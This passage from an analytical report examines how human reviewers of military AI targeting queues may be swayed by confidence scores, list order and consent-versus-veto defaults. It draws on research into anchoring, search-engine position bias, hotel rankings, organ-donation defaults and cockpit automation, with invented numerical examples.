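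The results behind those averages vary widely. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, studied more than 600 trial judges in three countries and found that misleading numbers affected their awards and sentences. Bystranowski and colleagues list four effects from this work, which shrink as the samples grow, from 0.95 with 58 participants to 0.33 and 0.14 with about 150. The 0.14 effect is too small to distinguish from zero. An experiment on officers would probably find a smaller effect than the dice study suggests.

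Random numbers are relatively weak anchors. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports reduced or null effects for them. Maniadis, in *Anchoring in economics*, describes a meta-analysis of 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for goods. The overall effect was moderate, smaller than early studies had reported, and stronger for anchors that were not random. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, an experiment with 1,968 participants and a preregistered analysis plan, anchors that seemed less informative had less effect.

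The famous experiments in which dice or a wheel of fortune swayed people's judgments are relevant to targeting, where the effect of a confidence score is likely to be stronger. The score comes from a system that an armed force has bought and approved, and it concerns exactly what the reviewer has to judge.

The reviews give less support to the idea that expertise or high stakes protect a reviewer. In Bystranowski's comparison of high and low anchors, the effect was 0.84 for legal professionals and 0.94 for lay people, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the metastudy, however, people who felt they knew more about the subject anchored less. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* links rewards for accuracy to smaller effects, but the metastudy, which varied rewards experimentally, found that they made little or no difference. A reward of a few euros for a good estimate is a poor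 test of how responsibility for a strike would affect anchoring.

### Adjustment or selective recall?

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor and adjust too little. In a later version of the theory, people stop at the first value that seems plausible. Suppose a reviewer finds any figure between 50 and 70 per cent plausible for nomination B. She would stop at 70 if the screen showed 88, and at 50 if it showed 30.

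Mussweiler and Strack instead attribute the effect to selective recall, which they call selective accessibility. People consider whether the anchor might be right, which brings supporting evidence to mind. A reviewer who wonders whether B could be 88 per cent likely to be a command post thinks of the antennas and parked vehicles. When she then makes her own estimate, she recalls these details more easily than the farm equipment beside them.

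*Playing dice with criminal sentences* tested this theory. After throwing the dice, participants classified words as incriminating or exculpatory as quickly as they could. They recognised incriminating words faster if the dice had given a high sentence, which suggests that the number had made incriminating arguments easier to bring to mind. Selective recall can also explain why a plausible anchor has any effect, since someone who finds the number plausible has no reason to adjust it.

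Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) consider this theory refuted and cite failures to replicate one of its central results (*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*). The metastudy's findings also fit adjustment better than selective recall.

Röseler and colleagues tested the adjustment theory, which predicts that people with less time will end up closer to the anchor. They ran four preregistered studies with 898 participants and found no such effect. In one, 180 people estimated river lengths, and their estimates averaged 1,567 km longer after high anchors than after low ones. People with a two-minute limit showed about as much anchoring as people with unlimited time.

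However, that study was a weak test of time pressure. The median participant with unlimited time spent 266 seconds on 30 rivers, or about 9 seconds per river. Those with a time limit spent a median of 124 seconds, but most completed only 12 to 17 rivers, or 7 to 10 seconds per river. They also reported feeling hardly more hurried than the others. The other three studies limited the time for each answer, so they are harder to dismiss.

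Other evidence suggests the opposite. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, anchoring on the AI's advice appeared to strengthen under time stress, and in the metastudy it increased when participants had to keep something else in mind. Psychologists can predict anchoring better than they can explain it, so it is hard to say whether extra time or a prompt to look for contrary evidence would help a reviewer more.

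Röseler's studies also give reason to doubt whether any of these findings apply to targeting. Anchoring was consistent when people typed in numbers but disappeared in a task where they chose between two answers, as reviewers do when they approve or reject a nomination. A score could therefore shift an officer's estimate without changing the decision.

A third theory, scale distortion, makes the same possibility more plausible. It holds that an anchor changes the number people use to express a belief but not the belief itself. Bystranowski and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants awarded more money when a plaintiff demanded more, but did not think the plaintiff had suffered more. An experiment on targeting should record both what reviewers decide and how likely they think it is that the target is genuine.

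### When moving towards the score is right

Suppose the reviewer's 40 per cent for nomination B comes from a satellite image, while the system's 88 per cent comes entirely from intercepted radio traffic. Assume also that both figures are well calibrated, that the two sources err independently, and that a command post was as likely as not before anyone looked. Bayes' rule then lets her multiply the odds:

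(0.40 ÷ 0.60) × (0.88 ÷ 0.12) ≈ 4.9

Odds of 4.9 to 1 correspond to a probability of 83 per cent. If she stops at 70 per cent, she has moved too little, because her weight of advice is 0.63 and the evidence justifies about 0.90.

The calculation fails if the system has used the same image. Suppose she and the software both estimate 80 per cent based on the same antennas. If she treats the score as separate evidence, she multiplies odds of 4 to 1 by 4 to 1 and gets 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. She has counted the antennas twice, and her estimate should have stayed at about 80 per cent. If the system interprets images more accurately than she does, its score would justify some change in her estimate, but less than a score from an independent source would.

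The dice had no relation to the truth, so any pull they had on judgment was a bias. An experiment that shows two groups scores of 0.60 and 0.90 and finds an index of 0.40 is harder to interpret. The researchers assign the scores at random, but the participants have reason to think that a working system produced them. The index shows that the scores changed the participants' judgment. To show that this change was a mistake, the researchers would have to tell participants that the scores were uninformative, or let them learn how accurate the scores usually are. The West Point cadets similarly had a reason to give more weight to an adviser that the survey described as well tested.

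A reviewer can judge this only if the screen shows where the score comes from. In the invented queue, "0.88" looks the same whether the software used the image she is reviewing, intercepted radio traffic or an old database.

### Displayed confidence

According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a useful score also needs metacognitive sensitivity, which means that the system shows high confidence when it is right and low confidence when it is wrong. For example, two systems might each classify 80 per cent of objects correctly. One displays 0.80 every time. The other displays 0.95 for half of the objects, and is right about 95 per cent of them, and displays 0.65 for the rest, and is right about 65 per cent of them. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second system's scores help a reviewer decide which nominations to check.

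People respond to differences in displayed confidence. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, users trusted the system less, agreed with it less and took longer to reach a diagnosis when its confidence was low. If reviewers of a target queue behave similarly, they will spend more time on nomination F, at 0.66, than on nomination A, at 0.92. That would be sensible if the scores are informative, but a false nomination with a high score would receive less scrutiny than one with a low score.

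The display can also affect how confident people feel. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that after people received an AI's advice, their confidence in the joint decision was much closer to the AI's confidence than their initial self-confidence had been. The match was even closer when they agreed with the AI's recommendation. According to a summary in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), people who had worked with a highly confident AI remained more confident in themselves after they stopped using it. Immediate feedback on their performance reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

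An analyst's shift towards the score could mislead the next person in the chain. Suppose an analyst would have been 60 per cent sure of nomination B on her own evidence, but reports 85 per cent after seeing the system's score of 88. A commander who receives both figures treats them as independent reports and multiplies the odds, which gives him 98 per cent. With her original 60 per cent, he would have got 92. The score's influence on the analyst has cut the chance of error he perceives from about one in twelve to one in forty, without any new evidence.

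Whether such a shift changes the outcome depends on the reviewer's decision criterion, the amount of evidence she requires before approving or rejecting. An increase in her confidence from 62 to 74 per cent makes no difference if she requires 90 per cent, but turns a rejection into an approval if she requires 70. In the card game in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), participants stated how confident they were that a card was red, saw the AI's confidence, stated their own again and then made a final guess. This procedure makes it possible to observe both the shift in confidence and the decision that follows.

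### Searching less with a helper

In *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices*, Gurney, Miller and Pynadath (2023) studied how framing and anchoring affect the effort people make alongside an AI helper. Their 397 participants tried to find the best setting for two on-screen dials. Each dial had 24 positions, giving 576 combinations, and participants could learn a combination's value only by testing it. They did two tasks alone and then two with an AI that controlled one dial.

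In the experiment, some participants saw their results as points gained and others as points lost. For about half of each group, the researchers also displayed the value of the best possible setting above the dials as an anchor.

With the helper, participants tested an average of 30 settings across the two tasks, compared with 43 when alone. Their scores, adjusted for the difficulty of each task, fell slightly, from 3.72 to 3.61. The drop in scores was concentrated among people who saw points lost, who tested 20 fewer settings and scored 0.19 lower. People who saw points gained tested 6 fewer settings and scored about as well as they did alone. Knowing the best possible value kept people searching, but their scores still fell. They tested about 6 fewer settings with the helper, compared with 19 fewer for people who didn't know it.

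Gurney and colleagues suggest that participants may have relied on the helper too much. Tiredness could also have played a part, since everyone worked alone first, but the only significant drop in searching between consecutive tasks came when the helper was introduced. A more serious problem is that people in the loss frame had searched more when working alone, so they had more room to cut back.

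The anchor in this study was a true statement of the best achievable result, which gave participants a goal. It was not an estimate from the AI, so the study provides little evidence about how strongly a confidence score pulls judgment. It is more useful as a warning that AI help may reduce effort. Participants tried about as many new regions with the AI as without it, but did less fine-tuning around settings they had already found, perhaps because they expected the AI to do it. An analyst could likewise open as many nominations as before but spend less time checking each one.

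### False precision

Showing nomination B's score as 0.8814 instead of 0.88 suggests that someone has measured the system's accuracy very carefully. *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision* reports that more precise prices anchor amateurs more strongly, but that extreme precision, such as a house listed at €978,781.63, can backfire with experts. The metastudy found that precision had little or no effect. Extra digits may therefore add little to a score's pull on a trained officer.

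The extra decimal places can still mislead her about the evidence. Suppose the developer tested the system on 50 objects that resembled B and it classified 44 of them (88 per cent) correctly. The standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 50), or about 0.046, so an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.79 to 0.97. That range includes the scores of nominations A, C and D. Narrowing it to one percentage point either side of 0.88 would take about 4,000 test objects, and supporting the third and fourth decimal places would take far more. The calculation also assumes that the test objects resemble those in the field.

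Displaying "about 0.9, from 50 test cases" would be less impressive but more informative. It would also give the reviewer a reason to open C's record before concluding that B is safer.

### Judging before seeing the score

A designer could weaken the pull of a score by hiding it until the reviewer has made her own estimate. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record their conclusion, the main evidence for it and their confidence from 0 to 100 per cent before they can see a language model's output. In a target queue, the reviewer would look at B's imagery and enter her own estimate of 40 per cent before seeing the score of 0.88. Critiquing systems go further and withhold their comments until the person has proposed a decision.

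Some evidence from the courtroom suggests that an earlier number can block the effect of a later one. When Englich and her colleagues had the defence speak first and ask for one month, the size of the prosecutor's demand no longer affected the sentence. But the defence's number may have become the new anchor, and a reviewer's own first estimate could do the same. The accounting proposal leaves open whether recording an estimate would reduce harmful reliance on the machine or entrench a wrong first answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the experts gave slightly more weight to their own first judgment than to the AI's advice in their final assessments. Holding on to a first judgment is a mistake if it is poor and the score rests on independent evidence.

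The reviewer's first estimate is useful regardless of how it affects her. It records what she thought before the machine influenced her, which makes it possible to calculate a weight of advice for every nomination and to check afterwards whether her revisions were improvements.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes that a person and an AI decide independently and that, if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. This was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. In a further comparison based on more than 50,000 human choices, it also outperformed advice with explanations, except when the people were no more accurate than chance. People who received advice could not tell right advice from wrong well enough, and overall they relied on it too little.

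An invented example shows how the arrangement works. Suppose each reviewer is right about 80 per cent of nominations, the software is right about 90 per cent, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 nominations:

| First reviewer and software | Nominations | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agree and are right | 720 | 720 |
| Agree and are wrong | 20 | 0 |
| Disagree, so a second reviewer decides | 260 | 208 |
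| Total | 1,000 | 928 |

The combined accuracy of 92.8 per cent is higher than either could reach alone. But disagreements tend to involve the hardest nominations, and the second reviewer will probably get fewer than 80 per cent of them right. If she gets fewer than 180 of the 260 right (about 69 per cent), the software alone would have been more accurate.

The total also counts a missed target and a strike on the wrong building as equal errors. A headquarters that considers wrong strikes worse could reject every nomination on which the first reviewer and the software disagree, though it would then miss more genuine targets. Neither rule helps with the 20 cases in which both are wrong, and that number would grow if the same decoy tended to cause errors by both. Both would identify the decoy as a rocket launcher, so the case would not go to a second reviewer.

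## Does the order of the list change which target is chosen?

Most people start at the top of a queue, even if they ignore every confidence score. Position bias is the extra chance of being chosen that an item gains from its place in a list. It is easy to confuse with the effect of quality. If reviewers approve nomination A more often than D, the reason may be that A is listed first, or that A has stronger evidence, which is also why the software put it first.

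To separate the effect of an item's position from the effect of the item itself, researchers show people the same items in different orders. If an item keeps its approval rate after moving down to fourth place, position makes no difference, and any drop is the effect of the move. Election officials create a similar comparison by rotating the order of candidates' names between ballot papers. Studies of web search and hotel booking make the comparison in detail.

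### The same results in a different order

Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008), in *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, paid 30 science students in Dublin to answer 16 questions using what the students believed was Google. It was a copy that returned Google's results for each query either in their normal order or in reverse. The researchers recorded which result each student clicked first:

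| | Shown first | Shown last |
|---|---|---|
| Google's top result | 70% | 10% |
| Google's tenth result | 41% | 2% |

Quality affected people's choices, since Google's first-ranked result did better than its tenth-ranked result in both positions. But the tenth-ranked result got four times as many first clicks at the top of the page as the first-ranked result got at the bottom. A separate group of 14 students, who saw the results in random order, largely agreed with Google about which were best, so anyone who read far enough could have recognised the better results.

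Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked students' eyes as they searched (*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, 2005). The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. When they clicked the first result, they had already looked at the second 57 per cent of the time and the fourth 17 per cent of the time.

The researchers then swapped the top two results for some participants, and judges rated which of the two was more relevant. Counting only searches in which a participant clicked exactly one of the two, the better result won as follows:

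| | Better result shown first | Better result shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Google's order | 19 of 20 | 2 of 7 |
| Top two swapped | 15 of 16 | 7 of 17 |
| Combined | 34 of 36 (94%) | 9 of 24 (38%) |

If position made no difference, the percentages in the two columns would be about the same. The counts are small and come from at most 22 students, who each ran several searches, so they are better evidence that the effect exists than of its size.

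People do notice a bad list to some extent. When Joachims and colleagues reversed all ten results, participants looked at more of them and clicked further down, but they still clicked on less relevant results. *In Google we trust*, by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, likewise reports that closer scrutiny did not make up for a degraded list. The two articles are hardly independent, though, because they share most of their authors and the same three conditions. In a separate experiment, *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank on web search*, Guan and Cutrell (2007) moved the correct result down the page, and people spent longer searching and found it less often.

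A German replication found a weaker effect of position. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, tested 25 students in 2016. Google's top result received about 80 per cent of first clicks when it was listed first, 55 per cent when listed second and 50 per cent when listed last. The drop from first to last place was 30 percentage points, compared with 60 in Dublin. In the German analysis, relevance influenced clicks much more than position did.

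The German students may have been unusually good at this. Most were studying library and information management or a related subject, and Schultheiß and colleagues suggest that their courses, or another decade of experience with search engines, could explain the difference. Their care also took time, with participants who saw the reversed list spending an average of 37.6 seconds on each results page, compared with 16.5 seconds for those who saw the normal one.

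### Opening a record and approving it

A simple model, often called the examination model, divides selection into two steps:

chance of selection = chance of being examined at that rank × chance of approval once examined

Suppose a reviewer has a 0.6 chance of examining the third target in the queue and a 0.4 chance of examining the fourth. Nomination C, the ammunition store, is third, and D, the air-defence radar, is fourth. If she approves half of the targets she examines, her chance of selecting C is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and her chance of selecting D is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. If C and D swap places, C's chance falls to 0.20 and D's rises to 0.30, although her judgment of each target has not changed.

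Swapping the two rows changes the expected number of civilian casualties but not the total number of strikes. Planners expect eight civilian casualties from a strike on C and none from a strike on D. Across 1,000 such queues, the original order leads to 300 strikes on C and an expected 2,400 civilian casualties. The swapped order leads to 200 strikes on C and an expected 1,600 civilian casualties.

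A careful reviewer would probably not approve C and D equally often. Suppose she approves C 30 per cent of the time and D 70 per cent. Moving D up to third place now raises its chance of selection from 0.28 to 0.42 and lowers C's from 0.18 to 0.12. The better candidate gains more from a good position because a reviewer who sees it is more likely to approve it.

Hotel bookings allow a test of this model on a much larger scale. In *The Power of Rankings*, Ursu (2016) analysed 166,036 searches on the travel site Expedia. In about a third of them, Expedia had listed the hotels in random order, so a hotel's place had nothing to do with its quality. The click rate was 6.2 percentage points higher for hotels in the first five places than for those in 21st place or lower. The advantage was 2.7 points for places 6 to 10 and 0.8 for places 16 to 20.

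Once someone had clicked on a hotel, its position no longer affected whether they booked it. When hotels were listed in random order, about 7 per cent of clicks led to a booking. That rate differed by an estimated 0.01 percentage points between the top five places and the bottom of the list, with a margin of error of about half a point. In the model's terms, rank changed the chance that people examined a hotel, but not the chance that they approved it.

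In the searches where Expedia used its own ranking, hotels near the top received more clicks and also more bookings per click, because Expedia had put the more suitable hotels there. The random order was necessary because an analyst with only those records would have attributed some of the effect of quality to position.

Greminger (2022), in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, used the same randomised searches to estimate how moving up the list affects a hotel's clicks and bookings. Moving from the middle of the list to the top added 1.82 percentage points to a hotel's click rate, about 40 per cent of the average, and increased bookings by a similar proportion. Attractive hotels gained more than unattractive ones, as the model predicts. Each place higher added about 0.05 percentage points to the click rate of the least attractive hotels and over 0.2 points to that of the most attractive.

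Expedia released only searches with at least one click, and it included a disproportionate number that ended in a booking. Ursu argues that the comparison between positions is still valid. However, the results may not hold for people who glanced at the list and left without clicking.

The hotel result suggests that the order of a target queue affects which files an analyst opens, but that once she has read a file, its contents matter more than its position. This limits the effect of order only if she has to open the file before approving the target. If staff can approve a target from its coloured card, they are choosing more as people do on a page of search results, from a title and two lines of text.

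A hotel guest also knows what she likes and bears the consequences of her own mistakes. A reviewer who is unsure how to weigh a radar against a command post has no such firm preference, so the order might still influence her choice after she has read both files.

### Stopping at the first good target

The examination model assumes a probability that people look at each position but doesn't explain it. In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, Craswell and Taylor (2008) tried to explain it by altering the rankings of a major search engine and comparing four hypotheses. The simple hypotheses that some users click the first result regardless of what it is, and that attention simply fades with distance from the top, both did poorly. A cascade model, in which people read from the top and leave as soon as they see a worthwhile result, best explained clicks in the early positions.

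In a cascade, the chance of selecting an item depends on everything above it:

chance of selecting the item at rank *k* = chance of approving it × chance of rejecting every item above it

If a reviewer has a single munition and approves half of what she examines, she reaches C only after rejecting A and B, which happens 25 per cent of the time. She reaches D 12.5 per cent of the time. With more munitions she can continue down the list after an approval, so her chance of examining each nomination increases:

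| Munitions available | A (1st) | C (3rd) | D (4th) | F (6th) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 25% | 12.5% | 3% |
| 2 | 100% | 75% | 50% | 19% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 87.5% | 50% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The reviewer in this table applies the same standards throughout and misjudges nothing, but the order of the list still determines which targets she chooses when munitions are scarce. She will almost never look at the drone workshop if she has one munition, while the order makes no difference if she has six.

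The cascade also implies that people are less likely to choose a good item when other good items are above it. Keane and colleagues cite experiments that fit this, in which people were more likely to choose a highly relevant result when it came before many irrelevant ones than when it came after other fairly relevant ones. D's chance of being chosen therefore depends partly on how strong A, B and C are that day.

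A reviewer choosing a target may be legally required to compare the options, unlike someone looking up who invented Java, who can stop at the first good answer. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an attacker who can choose between several military objectives for a similar advantage must select the one expected to endanger civilians least. A reviewer who stops at A, with six expected casualties, has not made that comparison, however carefully she has examined A.

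### Effort or trust

People may favour the top of a list because reading further takes effort, or because they trust whoever ordered it. Ursu found a way to separate these explanations. Expedia reserved certain places in its list for "opaque offers", advertisements for an unnamed hotel at a discount. Each offer pushed the next hotel down a place without changing its rank among the named hotels. Customers had no reason to think less of that hotel, but they still clicked on it less, which suggests that effort was the reason.

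Studies of search engines provide more support for trust as an explanation. Joachims and colleagues found that students looked at both of the top two Google results and still preferred the first, even when it was worse, and concluded that the students trusted Google's ranking. Glick, Richards and colleagues found that rank affects clicks partly because people have limited attention, but mainly because they extend the search engine's reputation to the results it ranks highly. Keane and colleagues thought it more likely that people settle for the first satisfactory result, citing an experiment in which the bias toward top results remained when the results appeared as simple text lists.

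Both explanations are probably true, and how much each one matters probably depends on the list. Travellers know they have to judge some differences between hotels for themselves, whereas Google had built its reputation on putting the best answer first. Targeting software is like Google in this respect, because armed forces buy it to find and prioritise targets.

A screen that shows all six nominations side by side, with the key evidence visible, should reduce the bias if effort is the main cause. If the main cause is trust, a reviewer who can see everything may still defer to the order, and she needs to know how the software produced it and how often its first choice has turned out to be the best.

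### What carries over to a target queue

The experiments with soldiers and cadets described earlier varied the source of the advice, not the order of a list, so they don't show how large position bias would be in a target queue. The Dublin and hotel figures shouldn't be used in place of a measurement of that bias.

Requiring reviewers to examine every nomination ought to reduce the bias most. If the reviewer in the C and D example always examines both, she has a 0.50 chance of selecting each, whichever comes first. An auditor can use a log to confirm that she opened both files, but not that she read them with equal care. Requiring her to compare the nominations before approving any would also prevent the early stopping in the cascade model.

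A short queue also helps. In the Cornell experiments, only five or six results fitted on the screen, and attention fell sharply below that point. Expedia's lists averaged about 26 hotels, and most people clicked on only one. All six nominations in the invented queue could fit on one screen, so a reviewer should be less likely to miss F. But position still mattered in the Cornell study when only two results were compared, even though the students usually saw both.

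Training may also help, if the German students' results were due to their courses. But the students took more than twice as long when the list was reversed, and a reviewer under a deadline may not have that time.

Deadlines cause more missed targets when the targets can move. If the reviewer spends five minutes on each nomination in turn, she starts on C, the ammunition store, after 10 minutes and on D, the radar, after 15. If half of all radars like D move within 15 minutes, D has a 50 per cent chance of still being there when she reaches it. In third place, its chance would have been 63 per cent. The store won't move, so putting it ahead of the radar reduces the chance of reaching the radar in time by 13 percentage points, with no benefit for the store. This would happen even if the reviewer were perfectly attentive and unbiased.

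Trust in the ranking is harder to assess because it is often justified. A reviewer who follows the order saves time, and loses little unless the order is wrong. The students with reversed lists had learned from years of normal results to trust the top of the page, and reviewers could learn the same habit from a reliable targeting system.

### Worklists, triage and caseloads

Some civilian professionals also work through queues ordered by software, and their work is more like targeting than booking a hotel is. In radiology, software can move a scan with a suspected bleed to the top of the worklist. The radiologist still reads every scan, but the order changes when she reads each one. A planned campaign against fixed targets works in much the same way when there is enough time and munitions for all of them.

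In emergency triage, staff also intend to see everyone, but a patient can deteriorate while waiting, so the delay affects the outcome, as it does for a radar that moves. Order matters even more in a risk-ranked caseload. An inspector with a list of a hundred addresses and time for ten visits will never see most of them, and whether an address is ranked tenth or eleventh decides whether it gets a visit. A headquarters with fewer munitions than nominated targets is in the same position.

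The same headquarters can move between these situations in a day. A queue that was a worklist in the morning becomes a caseload when half the aircraft are grounded, even though the screen looks the same. An experiment on targeting would have to vary the available time and munitions as well as the order of the list. Otherwise, its result might apply only when time and munitions are plentiful.

The medical comparison is limited because ranking mistakes harm different people in the two settings. When software puts a healthy patient's scan at the top of a worklist, it wastes a few minutes of a radiologist's time, and the serious harm falls on the patient it wrongly ranked low. In a target queue, a false nomination near the top can kill people, and civilians who live beside an ammunition store are safer the lower it appears. A design that pushes doubtful cases upwards can therefore work well in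 a hospital but could be dangerous in a targeting cell.

### One order for likelihood, value and urgency

So far the queue has followed the confidence scores, but a commander also cares how important a target is and how soon it will be gone. Software that produces a single list has to combine all three, and the formula determines which nomination gets the advantage of being listed first.

Suppose planners rate each target's military value from 0 to 10 and estimate the chance that it will move within the hour. All of these numbers are invented:

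| Nomination | Confidence | Value | Chance it moves | Confidence × value | Confidence × value × chance it moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rocket launcher | 0.92 | 6 | 0.70 | 5.52 | 3.86 |
| B, command post | 0.88 | 8 | 0.30 | 7.04 | 2.11 |
| C, ammunition store | 0.81 | 5 | 0.05 | 4.05 | 0.20 |
| D, air-defence radar | 0.79 | 9 | 0.40 | 7.11 | 2.84 |
| E, supply vehicle | 0.74 | 2 | 0.90 | 1.48 | 1.33 |
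| F, drone workshop | 0.66 | 7 | 0.05 | 4.62 | 0.23 |

Ranking the targets by confidence alone puts them in order from A to F. Multiplying confidence by value gives the expected value of a strike, and the order becomes D, B, A, F, C, E. Multiplying that by the chance that the target moves gives the expected loss from waiting, and the order becomes A, D, B, E, F, C. The ammunition store (C) is third, fifth or last, depending on the formula. None of the three formulas takes civilian harm into account.

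A reviewer who sees target A at the top of the list can't tell whether it is there because of a high confidence score, its importance or the chance that it will soon leave. Each reason calls for a different response. If A is first only because it may soon move, she should read it first, but she has no reason to think it is the best target. Showing confidence, importance and urgency in separate columns that she can sort would make the reason clear, but it would also crowd the screen and give her a little more work.

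Online shops face a milder version of the problem, since they can rank products to maximise revenue, sales or the customer's benefit. In simulations based on the Expedia data, Greminger found that ranking for any one of these goals improved all three, compared with both a random order and Expedia's own. Hotels that people liked gained the most from a high place, so promoting them advanced all three goals. Earlier studies of the same data had found larger conflicts between the goals. A military headquarters has less reason to expect its goals to align, because a supply vehicle can be easy to identify and likely to escape but matter little to the campaign.

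A ranking can also reinforce itself. Keane and colleagues warn that a search engine that learns from clicks may keep promoting a page because its high rank attracted the clicks. Likewise, if developers retrain targeting software on past approvals, a type of target that the first version happened to rank highly will get more approvals, and the next version may rank it even higher.

Small differences in the inputs matter most when two nominations are nearly tied. By expected value, D leads B by 7.11 to 7.04. If the planner had rated the radar at 8.9 instead of 9, D would have scored 7.03 and B would be first. Hardly anyone could defend a difference of a tenth of a point on such a scale, yet it decides which target gets the advantage of being listed first. A designer could show the two as tied or alternate their order between reviewers.

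## What changes when silence counts as approval?

The order of a queue matters most for the nominations at the bottom, which a reviewer may never reach. By default, the software holds these in consent mode until the reviewer approves them, whereas in veto mode it goes ahead unless the reviewer objects.

Both modes come from a scale that engineers devised for undersea robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and manipulators from a distance. Their ten levels of automation appear in a later study of drones by Cummings and Mitchell, *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, in roughly these terms:

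| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives |
| 3 | Narrows them down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then carries it out |
| 7 | Carries it out, then informs the person |
| 8 | Informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Informs the person only if it decides to |
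| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

Consent mode is level 5 and veto mode is level 6. Engineers also call them management by consent and management by exception. A person can stop any strike at either level, and the two screens could look almost identical.

One system can work at several levels of automation at once. Cummings and Mitchell separate flying a drone, navigating it and managing its weapons, and a designer can automate each to a different degree. A targeting system might detect objects at level 7, propose a munition at level 4 and release it at level 5. Saying that "a human approves" therefore means little without specifying which step.

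### Why people keep the default

A reviewer who has time to respond may still leave the default in place simply because changing it takes more effort. If stopping a strike requires a typed justification and letting it proceed requires nothing, the designer has made striking the easier choice.

People may also treat a default as advice. A headquarters that sets its software to strike unless someone objects presumably expects most of the proposals to be sound. A reviewer who draws that conclusion may be right, in which case following the default isn't an error.

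A default also sets the point from which people count gains and losses, and they generally give losses more weight. In veto mode, the strike on nomination A in the invented queue is already planned, so cancelling it feels like giving up the destruction of a rocket launcher. In consent mode, the starting point is an intact launcher, and the reviewer has to accept six expected civilian casualties to destroy it. She could weigh the same facts differently in the two modes.

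People tend to blame an omission less than an act that does the same harm. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice*, used the example of a tennis player who knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a dish. Many participants thought it worse for him to recommend the dish than to say nothing while the opponent ordered it. In veto mode, a reviewer can let a wrong strike through by doing nothing, whereas in consent mode the reviewer has to approve it. The prospect of lighter blame should therefore make reviewers readier to let a doubtful strike through in veto mode.

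### Organ donors

The best-known evidence on defaults concerns organ donation. For *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and had to confirm or change their donor status. When the default was not to donate, 42 per cent chose to be donors, compared with 82 per cent when the default was to donate. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79 per cent of them agreed to donate. Changing the answer took a mouse click, so effort can hardly explain the gap of 40 percentage points between the two defaults.

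Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent of people were registered as willing donors where they had to opt in, against more than 85 per cent where they had to opt out. The number of actual donations differed much less. They estimated that an opt-out rule raised it by about 16 per cent. The effect was smaller because relatives, doctors and hospitals also affect whether a donation takes place. A military lawyer or a weaponeer could provide a similar check on a strike, but only if the nomination doesn't go ahead by default without their review.

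Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies with a total of 73,675 participants in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*. The average effect of making an option the default was 0.68 standard deviations. By a standard conversion, if half of people get an option when they have to ask for it, about 77 per cent would get it if it were the default. The effect varied widely between studies, and was stronger where the default seemed to signal an endorsement or to make people feel they already had the option.

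In *The Effectiveness of Nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) put the average effect of many kinds of choice architecture at 0.43. That average is probably too high, because journals publish striking results more readily than null ones. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias* and got 0.04. For the group of interventions that includes defaults, their evidence was inconclusive. An average across such different interventions can hide a few that work well, so the correction doesn't show that defaults have no effect. But it leaves little basis for predicting how often an officer would let a default strike go ahead when she had time to stop it.

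The default determines the outcome of every nomination the reviewer never reaches, even if it has no influence on her judgment.

### Pilots who gave consent

*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for automation that needs the pilot's explicit consent. The reason pilots gave most often was control. Their preference shifted towards veto mode, in which the automation acts unless the pilot objects, when time was short, the workload was high or the task was less critical. These conditions can conflict in targeting, where a decision may be both urgent and highly critical.

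Asking pilots for consent didn't ensure that they noticed what they were agreeing to. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In each descent, either the instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation was about to carry it out incorrectly. Pilots often missed these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop the automation.

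Pilots were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives an example from the flight computer. When a pilot changes the landing runway, some computers also delete the altitude limits stored for the approach. That makes sense if the aircraft will land from the opposite direction, but not if it is moving to a parallel runway. Pilots tend to check that the change they asked for has happened, so they often overlook the deletion. A reviewer who approves a strike on a nominated building could likewise check the building and overlook that the software has switched to a larger munition.

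The experiment had no veto condition, so it doesn't show whether consent or veto is safer. It may also make consent look better than it is, because every descent contained something to catch. A reviewer who has approved dozens of sound nominations in a row has less reason to look for a bad one.

### Drones that fire unless stopped

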